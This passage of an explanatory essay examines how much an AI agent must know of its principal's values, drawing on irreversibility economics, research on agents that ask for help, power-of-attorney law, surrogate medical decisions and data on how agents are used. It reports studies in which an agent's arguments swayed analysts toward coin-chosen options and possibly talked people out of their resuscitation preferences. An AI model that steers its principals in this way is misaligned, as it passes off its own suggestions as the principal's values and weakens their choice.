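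Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the early proofs cover all-or-nothing choices, like selling a cabinet, and benefits that grow in proportion to the amount chosen. When people can act by degrees, the irreversibility effect sometimes fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails for people who are very reluctant to shift spending from one year to another. Say Ana lives off her mother's wine collection by selling some each year, and doesn't know what the last cases will fetch. If she badly wants a steady income, she may hold back a large reserve. If she expects to learn the price in good time, she might hold back less and sell more wine now. Narain and colleagues argue that such exceptions are rather special and probably matter little in practice.

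Less evidence exists about how large option values are. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental policy, describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents needed compensation worth over three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement to commit at once instead of waiting a year to learn more. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, by contrast, option value justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world.

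### Not knowing what you will want

Ana may not know the answer herself yet. The redwood forest raises mainly questions of fact, such as how many people would visit it, whereas the cabinet raises a question about how she will feel later. The formula for option value works for both. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives option value entirely from uncertainty about future preferences and finds that it can be a powerful reason to conserve things.

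Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus, or sets of options from which they will pick one later. If Ana knew exactly what she wanted, a menu would be worth as much to her as the best thing on it, and adding anything else would make no difference. But a person may value a menu of two things more than a menu of either one alone. Kreps proved that somebody who chooses in this way, under a few further conditions, behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She values a menu A at

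V(A) = Σ p(s) max u_s(x),

where s is a state of mind she might be in later, p(s) is its probability, u_s(x) is how much she would then value x, and the maximum is over everything in A. The menu "keep" is worth €75 to Ana, and the menu "sell next month" is worth €95. A menu with both is worth €141.50.

This gives the agent something useful to ask in the meantime. Ana may not know whether she wants the cabinet, but she can probably say whether she would give up €5 to decide later. If she would, the agent knows what to do today. (It can't take for granted that she wants more options. Somebody who is trying to stop smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes.)

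Ana's choice between menus doesn't reveal why she wants to wait. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard versions of Kreps's model can't separate tastes from beliefs. Ana may think there is a 30 per cent chance that she will want the cabinet very much. Or she may think the chance is 60 per cent, but that she would want it only half as much. Suppose that money would also matter half as much to her in that case, and 1.75 times as much in the other. Every menu then has the same value on both accounts, because only the products of p and u enter the sum.

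An agent can decide whether to wait without distinguishing probabilities from tastes, but it needs the distinction to predict Ana's answer, because a probability is a belief about what will happen and a taste is part of her values. Sadowski separates them by looking at how a person's choice between menus changes with outside events. For instance, Ana might pay more to postpone the decision if she were about to move to a bigger flat.

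### A small risk, a thousand times

When a task contains many irreversible steps, a risk that seems negligible at each step can become large over the whole task. Suppose an agent answers Ana's messages to her brother, and each reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of offending him so badly that he never speaks to her again. The chance that they are still on speaking terms after 1,000 replies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the agent would have to cut the risk of each reply to about one in 100,000.

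A thousand grocery orders, by contrast, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a €20 mistake, have a total expected loss of €20, and no mistake affects later orders. With the messages, one mistake ends everything that would have followed, so the tolerable risk per step is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

The figure of 37 per cent assumes that each reply has a 0.1 per cent risk of going wrong if nothing has gone wrong before it. That assumption is reasonable for slips in wording, which are failures of skill, but usually not for gaps in the agent's knowledge of values. If the only danger is that the agent doesn't know how much Ana's brother minds jokes about his divorce, one answer from Ana removes that danger from all the remaining replies. Length then adds little to what the agent must know, just as with repeated decisions of one kind, but the agent needs Ana's answer before it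 makes the first joke.

### An agent with someone to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how long such an agent must go on asking in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent meets a new situation at each of T steps, and either acts by itself or asks a mentor to show it what they would do. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of getting through the whole task without catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

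Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee in general that both its regret and the share of steps at which it has to ask will shrink to zero as tasks get longer. If the share of queries shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that a mentor could be certain to get through while the agent is almost certain to meet disaster.

A numerical example shows the idea of the proof. Each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that learns which action is safe in one section learns nothing about the others.

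An agent with a million steps to take asks the mentor 1,000 times, so at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. In those sections it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 40,000, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000. The mentor knows every section and is never in danger.

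This mentor's rule has no pattern that would let the agent predict an answer it hasn't heard. Real principals are presumably more regular. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's rate of queries can fall toward zero if the mentor's rule comes from a known and simple enough set of candidate rules. They measure simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidates include every possible combination of answers.

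Suppose the agent knows that Ana wants to keep everything made before a certain year and sell the rest, but doesn't know which year. Any single object might be kept or sold, depending on the year. But if two objects differ in age, no cutoff year would lead to selling the older and keeping the younger, so the VC dimension is 1.

Even with a rule this simple, an adversary who chose the objects could keep presenting ones from the years the agent is unsure about. The theorem therefore also requires some randomness in which situations arise. That randomness is unnecessary if the candidates meet a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, which means that even such an adversary could force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner.

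The agent that achieves this mostly follows the rules that have best fitted the mentor's answers so far. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has never taken in a similar enough situation, so the mistakes it still makes are mild.

### Getting something done as well

An agent that only had to avoid catastrophe could do so by leaving the house untouched. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which situations they meet next.

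The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why an agent can't safely learn about irreversible actions by trying them. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't know which is which until it has chosen. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or start again. Some of it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so an agent in Hell is rated as performing perfectly because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

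Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so ending up in Hell counts fully against it. They divide its regret into two parts: how much worse its situations are than those the mentor would have reached, and how much worse it acts in them than the mentor would. Under the same conditions as before, they prove that both the total regret and the number of queries grow no faster than about

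T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a query both shrink towards zero. They may shrink very slowly, however. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its third column is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Dimensions of a situation (n) | Exponent | Share of a million steps with a query | How much longer a task must be to halve that share |
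|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 16 times |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | About 4 million times |

Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n. Their agent also starts with no earlier decisions to learn from, and they expect that a stock of them could considerably reduce the number of queries. An agent clearing a house today would certainly begin with a good idea of what people keep. But Ana's whole life has far more than ten dimensions, and an agent that ran all of it might never be able to stop asking safely.

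### Which situations are alike?

Everything here depends on the agent recognising when a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally,

|P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

P(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and π(s) is what the mentor would do there. The right-hand side is a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. Their example is a spot on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably indicate a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description would place the two spots far apart.

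The agent never observes P, and nobody tells it what counts as a catastrophe. It sees only what the mentor does. If Ana says "keep that", she may be acting on a value, such as how much she would miss the object, or on a fact, such as its being an antique. The agent doesn't need to know which. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. So an agent needs very little knowledge of values to avoid irreparable harm if it can consult someone who has that knowledge.

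But the agent needs some knowledge of Ana's values to know when to consult her. With X-rays, medicine determines which differences matter. In the house, an agent that has heard Ana say "throw it away" about a box of old phone bills will do the same with the box of letters, unless its measure of distance reflects that people treasure letters. Plaut and colleagues require the agent to detect perfectly when it is far from anything it knows, but not to have a full description of what makes situations alike. They acknowledge that such detection remains a hard problem.

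They conclude that, in general, an agent that can learn a rule where no mistake is fatal can also learn it where some are, provided it can ask for help. The rule is the same in both cases, so irreversibility doesn't add to the principal's trade-offs, but it does mean the agent must ask more questions. An agent that can recover from its mistakes may act on its guess and hear afterwards if it was wrong, whereas a cautious agent has to check its guess first in every unfamiliar region, including the many where the guess was right.

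### When waiting does its own damage

Doing nothing can be as final as acting, so asking and waiting are not always the safe choices assumed above. Sunstein points out that acting and waiting often both carry irreversible losses. A government that waits to learn more about climate change lets gases build up that will stay in the air for centuries, while one that acts at once can't recover the money it spends on equipment.

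A similar problem arises with the house. A ninety-one-year-old friend of Ana's mother has asked for the sewing box. If the agent gives it to her and Ana wanted it, Ana can hardly demand it back. But if the agent waits until Ana feels able to decide, the friend may die first.

The calculation for the cabinet already allows for costs of this kind. If the dealer's price next month were below about €36, waiting would be worth less than €100 and the agent should sell today. But if today's offer is the only one, the agent has to decide for good and a rough guess is no longer enough. It must know whether the chance that Ana wants the cabinet is above or below 40 per cent. With the sewing box, it must also weigh her attachment to the box against her wish to be kind to an old woman, which it could avoid doing if it were able to wait.

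The theorems on asking for help don't cover this problem, because they assume that the mentor always answers immediately and that asking is as safe as anything the mentor would do. An agent with a real principal has to foresee the deadline and ask while she can still answer. In the sewing box case, asking Ana one question before she stopped wanting to talk about the house would have been enough.

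### What has to come back

The other difficulty is deciding which actions are irreversible. Strictly speaking, all of them are. Sunstein notes that time runs one way, so a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. He also notes that some permanent losses, such as a wisdom tooth, hardly matter. When people call an action reversible, they usually mean that somebody could restore what they cared about in the earlier state.

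The OECD chapter makes a similar point about forests. If farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest that looks just like it may eventually grow in its place, but with different ecological features. A biologist who studied the species that lived there would consider the forest gone, even if somebody who only wanted a pleasant walk under trees would consider it restored.

Suppose the agent sells a dinner service from the house, Ana objects, and within a day it finds an identical set for the same price. That fully undoes the mistake if she just wanted good plates, but not if she wanted the ones her grandmother used. Sunstein thinks that when people call a loss irreversible, they often mean that the thing was unique and that they didn't value it in the way they value money. An agent that recorded the plates as worth €80 to Ana might predict her choices correctly and still misunderstand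 what would make up for losing them.

An agent can't sort actions into reversible and irreversible before it learns anything about its principal's values. Penalties for side effects have the same problem. Rough knowledge is mostly enough in both cases, since nearly everyone regards a new washing machine as replaceable and family letters as irreplaceable.

Objects that seem replaceable but aren't are more dangerous, because the agent has no reason to ask about them. The dealer might keep his promise and sell the cabinet back to Ana within the month, after sanding and varnishing it at his own expense. He would think he was returning it in better condition. But if her mother had marked Ana's height in pencil inside the door on every birthday, the sale became irreversible when he sanded off the marks.

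## How do law and medicine limit people who decide for others?

People have long let others sell their furniture, run their bank accounts and even decide whether doctors should keep them alive. None of these agents knew everything their principals cared about, and nobody could blame them for missing a detail like pencil marks inside a cabinet door. Lawmakers and doctors have therefore had to work out what an agent may do with partial knowledge.

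A power of attorney is a document that lets an agent act in someone's place. Each US state has its own law on these documents, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) as a model that states can adopt. The Act covers property and money but not health care. People often sign a power of attorney in case they become unable to manage their affairs, so the agent may have to act when the principal can no longer answer questions or notice mistakes.

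### Permission by subject

Suppose Ana lives in a state that has adopted the Act and wants her brother to look after her affairs. The optional form in section 301 lists thirteen subjects, including real property, banks, insurance, lawsuits, retirement plans and taxes. Ana initials each subject she wants him to handle. If she initials only banks and taxes, he needs to know which bills she would rather dispute than pay, but not whether she would be willing to sell her flat.

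She can also initial a single line that covers all thirteen subjects, but her brother would then need to know far more about her.

The subjects are kinds of property and business, which don't always match what a person cares about. The drafters recognised that money and medical care often depend on each other. If Ana's brother controls her savings while a friend makes her medical decisions, the two need to work together to choose sensibly between a nursing home and care at home. Section 114 requires the brother to cooperate with the friend unless the document provides otherwise.

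### Selling a flat and giving away €50

Under section 201, an agent may do certain things only if the document expressly grants the power to do them. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive an account or insurance policy when the principal dies, and passing the agent's authority to someone else. Ana doesn't grant these powers by initialing a subject, or even by giving her agent permission to do everything she could do herself. The form lists them after a warning, and she has to initial each one separately.

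According to the official comments, the reason is the risk to the principal's property and estate plan (her arrangements for who gets what after her death). The restricted acts are only roughly the ones that have high stakes or are irreversible. If Ana has initialled real property, section 204 lets her brother sell her flat for €300,000 without further permission. He still may not give her godson €50, although the sale has far more at stake and is about as hard to undo.

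Ana receives €300,000 for the sale but nothing for the gift. The two acts may also require different kinds of knowledge. A valuer who has never met Ana can judge whether €300,000 is a fair price, but whether her godson should have €50 depends almost entirely on what she wants. To make the express grant, Ana has to answer part of that question herself while she still can.

Once she has allowed gifts, section 217 limits what her brother can give each person in a year to the annual exclusion from federal gift tax, unless she sets a different limit. His authority therefore depends on how much money is at stake. He must also follow her objectives if he knows them. If he doesn't, he has to consider her best interest, including her future needs, her taxes and her history of giving.

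### Authority without an expiry date

A power of attorney that Ana signs at thirty can still be valid when she is seventy, because under section 110 the passage of time doesn't end an agent's authority unless the document says so. Events that do end it include Ana's death, her revoking it, and the completion of its purpose. If her agent is her husband, his authority normally ends when either of them files for divorce. The rule therefore ends his authority because of an event that may change what she wants, regardless of how many years have passed.

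This is only weak evidence that long tasks need no extra knowledge of values. The drafters had a practical reason to avoid an expiry date, because a power that lapsed after ten years might end when its principal was too ill to sign another. Ana can also revoke her power at any time while she is well, so she has less need for an expiry date.

An older distinction in American common law seems to depend more on the length of the task. A general agent carries on a continuing series of transactions, as a shop manager does, while a special agent handles a single transaction or a few unconnected ones. Traditionally, the distinction mattered mostly when an agent did something without permission. A supplier could usually assume that a shop manager had the ordinary powers of the job, and the shop's owner might have to honour a deal the manager had no permission to make. People dealing with a special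 agent had more reason to check what the agent was allowed to do.

That rule determines who bears a loss, and it doesn't measure how much an agent must know about its principal. A person who ordered Ana's groceries for ten years would probably count as a general agent, though the job involves only a few of her preferences. Someone she authorised to negotiate one divorce settlement would be a special agent, though the settlement could affect her home, her savings and her time with her child.

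### When the agent doesn't know

Under Section 114, an agent must always act on what they actually know the principal would reasonably expect, or in her best interest where they don't know. The document can't remove this duty. If Ana has told her brother that she hopes to return to her flat after a long illness, he can't sell it just because he has a good offer. If he has no reason to think she hopes to return, he must judge what would be best for her.

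The section doesn't separately require the agent to find out more, although the agent must normally act with care. The Act doesn't require the principal to write down what she expects, but the comments advise her to do so if her wishes might look contrary to her interests. They give the example of a principal who wants to invest in her agent's business to help the agent's family. Without a written statement, a court might mistake the investment for disloyalty.

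An agent can therefore start with ordinary assumptions about what people want. The principal only has to correct those assumptions where her wishes are unusual, as Ana's are about the chipped ashtray.

| Rule | When it applies | Feature of the task it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Initialling each subject (section 301) | The agent is to handle another kind of property or business | Breadth |
| Express grant (section 201) | An act could use up property or change who inherits | Stakes and reversibility, loosely |
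| Limit on gifts (section 217) | A gift to one person is large | Stakes |
| No lapse with time (section 110) | However old the document is | None: horizon makes no difference |
| Known expectations, then best interest (section 114) | Every act | None of the four |

### Deciding for a patient

When a patient can't make a medical decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. The surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. The other common standard is the patient's best interests. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that most people leave no written instructions, and that existing instructions often don't cover the situation that arises.

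A typical decision for a surrogate is whether doctors should try to restart a patient's heart. There are two options, one offering a chance of survival and the other leading to death, and the decision can't be reversed if the patient dies. Pain, independence, religion and family may all influence what she would want, but the surrogate only needs to know whether she would say yes or no. The question is whether people who have known her for decades know which she would choose.

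*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier discussions of the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy either.

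Random guesses on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time, so 68 per cent suggests that surrogates know something about what patients want. But much of this may be general knowledge of what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and all but five said yes. Their surrogates predicted correctly in 96 per cent of cases, but identified only one of the five who would refuse. A stranger who guessed yes every time would have been right in 97.5 per cent of cases.

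Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each group says yes. Here 97.5 per cent of patients and 97.5 per cent of surrogates said yes, so pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. With p₀ at 0.96, κ is only about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, it was slightly below zero.

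Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested how well general knowledge of people's preferences predicts what a particular patient wants. They used surveys of Americans to write one rule for all patients, which used no information about the individual except her medical condition. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance that she could reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent.

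### Does talking help?

Later studies found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of research on patients who might lose their mental abilities, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent and a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

The evidence on discussion has become a little more encouraging. Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, ran a randomised trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. A trained health worker led a structured conversation that usually lasted about an hour, with a short second session for many pairs. Each patient and surrogate then answered separately whether treatment should aim to prolong life or provide comfort in two situations. The share of pairs that agreed on both rose from 42 to 61 per cent, compared with a rise from 39 to 50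 per cent under usual care. (If both were unsure, the trial counted this as disagreement.)

*Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (2022) found a smaller effect. Agreement stayed the same or improved on all twelve questions after the discussion, but not by a statistically significant amount. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites earlier findings that discussions made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" without making them clearly more accurate. If so, some conversations mainly increase the surrogate's confidence, which is dangerous when the decision is irreversible.

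An hour of good conversation therefore seems to help, but many pairs still disagree afterwards. Even a single yes or no, which is very little knowledge of a person's values, can be hard to learn. Ana's agent could ask her whether she wanted a cabinet and wait for the answer, but a surrogate has to predict the patient's answer from conversations that took place before anyone knew the question.

### Predicting preferences by computer

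Shalowitz and colleagues proposed that a computer might do better if it knew which kinds of people want which treatments. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this into a formal proposal in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would draw on a survey of many people's backgrounds, attitudes and treatment choices. It would use the answers of people similar to a new patient to estimate what she would want.

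One objection is that a prediction could be right about a patient's choice but still fail to respect her, because it might not include any reason she would recognise as her own. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) explains that critics think a person's own values should guide her treatment, rather than correlations with her age, race or income.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggested a personalised predictor (P4), a language model trained further on material by or about the individual patient. The aim would be to learn her values while she could still express them, for use when she no longer could.

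The proposal drew many replies, and Earp and colleagues answer them in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They group the objections into four kinds:

- language models may be too unreliable, since a change in wording can change their answers
- the training data may invade the patient's privacy, and what she posts on social media may not reflect what she really wants
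- the predictor may not be accurate enough to justify its cost when there are alternatives
- relying on it may damage relationships between patients and their families

They accept that some of these concerns are valid but see them as reasons for careful design and testing. They have not yet completed and tested a full prototype. They also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. Nobody could expect a surrogate to do much better, because patients don't always give the same answer twice.

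*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the closest thing to a working P4. Two earlier critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped develop it. The study used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more personal preferences. All three predicted better than the people's partners did, but the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and knowing more about the individual had not removed most of the errors.

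Earp and colleagues point out a deeper problem with testing such predictions in real use. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask whether she would have agreed. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. So researchers have to rely mostly on hypothetical questions, and they can't use a predictor's most serious mistakes to improve it.

### Training an agent to speak for you

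In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants chose the activities and goals that mattered most to them and rated, from 1 to 10, how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then they considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each one, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation, and their feedback went into the agent's next prompt.

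After reading the agent's recommendation, participants said they agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. Its recommendations matched their original choices in only 56 cases (74.7 per cent). With hindsight, a rule that chose resuscitation in the first two scenarios and refused it in the other three would have matched 53, without using any information about the participants.

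In those nine cases, the agent's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or the agent may have talked them out of it with a fluent explanation. Either way, an agent can't judge how well it knows someone by whether they agree with it afterwards.

Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one stated preference during the scenarios. One reduced her tolerance for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, in which a long illness led to a nursing home. The agent had recorded her earlier answers correctly, but she hadn't yet thought about that kind of life. Participants disagreed about how much authority such an agent should have. Some wanted it only to help them work out their wishes, while others imagined it defending those wishes in a family dispute or making decisions with a human's approval.

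### Less knowledge or less damage?

Dividing authority by subject reduces what each agent must know. When gifts require an express grant, somebody still has to decide who should get Ana's money, but Ana makes part of that decision herself and has to think about it earlier.

Other rules limit the damage from bad agents. Ana's brother normally has to keep records and show them to her if she asks. Her relatives or caregiver can ask a court to review what he has done. If he breaks the Act, section 117 requires him to restore her property to the value it would have had without the violation. This remedy works if he steals €5,000 or carelessly forgets to insure the flat.

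But it does little about honest ignorance. Suppose he sells her piano at a fair price, within his authority and after reasonable care, without knowing that she loved it. He followed the expectations he actually knew and did what seemed best for her, so he has probably broken no rule, even though Ana now has €2,000 instead of the piano. The best-interest standard lets agents act on rough knowledge of the principal's values, but the principal bears the loss when those values are unusual.

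A wrong medical decision may leave no patient alive to compensate, but doctors still rely on surrogates who mispredict the patient's choice about a third of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues give other reasons to let relatives decide, including respect for their place in the patient's life and the patient's own wishes about who should choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of tools that predict a patient's preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should still determine how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use such a tool because they decided by the patient's best interests and weren't trying to predict her choice.

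A daughter's right to decide for her mother therefore doesn't show that she knows her mother's values well enough. Part of the case for giving her that right is that she is family, so an AI agent with the same accuracy shouldn't necessarily have the same authority.

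## What does the use of AI agents show about the four dimensions?

Companies that run AI agents keep records of how long the agents work, how often they take actions that cannot be undone, and when they stop to ask questions. These records are only indirect evidence of how much an agent needs to know about its principal, because an agent may ask too little or too much.

### What agents do now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines two kinds of use. One is use through Anthropic's API, a service that lets other companies build Claude models into their own products. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. A Claude model scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent acted without human direction.

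Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so the low figure probably reflects programming more than agents in general. An agent that answered Ana's messages would take an irreversible action every few minutes.

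The study also can't show how often a whole task includes an irreversible step, because its data cover individual API actions. If a task took forty actions, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 1 − 0.992⁴⁰, or about 27 per cent. But such actions probably cluster, since one agent may send emails all day while another never sends any.

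All these figures have other limits. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications, which they checked against internal data where they could. They couldn't always tell real actions from tests. For example, autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic doesn't know whether real money was involved. Long tasks also count for more in the sample because they contain more actions.

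### Longer runs

The other kind of use is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. Anthropic found that Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in early January 2026, though this threshold then fell somewhat.

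An agent's running time is a poor measure of a task's horizon, because a faster model does the same work in less time. OpenAI instead estimates how long a person would need. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70 per cent of users of its coding agent, Codex, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6 per cent of a sample of individual users had delegated more than eight hours of work. A model made these estimates. One long request was enough for a user to count, so the typical request may be much shorter.

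These longer tasks may require agents to know more about what people want, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that users still supply much of that knowledge. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

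A user presumably conveys most of her preferences through the planning decisions. If she has made those, the agent can work for a long time on what she has already told it. More expert users also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to twelve. Experts may give the agent more facts, a clearer account of what they want, or both, but we can't tell which from the study.

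In some sessions, however, Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. In those sessions it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. Gaps in its knowledge of the user's values could do the most damage there, because it was choosing the aims as well as the means and working longest between instructions.

### What agents stop to ask

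In the earlier study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these questions may not have been about the principal's values, so the increase may not show that harder tasks require knowing more about those values. Anthropic published the most common reasons Claude Code stopped, and the last column of this table sorts them by what the agent lacked.

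| Why Claude stopped | Share | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference or a technical judgement |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A preference or a fact |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

The two rows that could clearly involve preferences add up to 48 per cent. The share of stops that did involve them is probably lower, since programmers often choose between approaches on technical grounds. At least a third of the stops were for facts or access, which an agent would need even if it knew its user's values perfectly. Requests for approval are harder to classify, because the agent can learn something about what the user wants from a refusal.

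People's reasons for interrupting Claude support the same conclusion. They interrupted to supply technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and to change the requirements in only 5 per cent.

The published reasons also don't separate simple tasks from complex ones, so the extra questions on complex tasks could all be about error messages. A very complex task, such as writing a compiler (one of Anthropic's examples), can still be narrow.

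How often an agent asks also depends on how its developers built it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine one agent with the same model, tools and request at five levels of autonomy. At the middle level, the user is a consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks her about her preferences and, separately, for things only she has, such as a password. At a higher level it would ask less, though her values would be no simpler. The number of questions an agent asks therefore can't show how much it needed to know about her values unless we also know how well the result suited her.

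### Whose preference is it?

Even asking a principal about their preferences may not reveal any. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a policy recommendation. They faced four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, and it then made the best honest case for that option.

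The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says that in such cases the decision depends on "the experience and values of whoever makes the call". Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches. If the agent recommends one of them and records the answer as its user's preference, it may be recording its own suggestion. An agent that presented both options neutrally might learn more, but the trial didn't test that. The decisions in the trial also depended partly on how to read evidence, so people may be harder to sway on questions about how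 they want to live.

### What people would hand over

Usage records mainly cover programming, but surveys cover other areas of life. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for 2,601 ratings in total. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

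Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest. Personal finance scored 2.07, physical health 1.95 and mental health 1.51. For mental health tasks, 32 per cent of answers were "none".

People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. The survey's closest measures of stakes were how much a task affected the person's own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither predicted how much automation people wanted in a statistical model that controlled for the other factors. But those factors included trust, which higher stakes may reduce, so the result doesn't show that stakes are irrelevant.

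The survey can't isolate the effects of length, breadth, stakes or reversibility, because Wheeler and colleagues chose the tasks to cover common activities rather than to vary these properties. Tasks also received fewer than 60 ratings each on average, too few for reliable comparisons between them. The participants were mostly familiar with AI, and they judged descriptions rather than working agents.

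Their written answers are more informative about timing. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work and leave the last step to them. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any.

### Twenty students and an email

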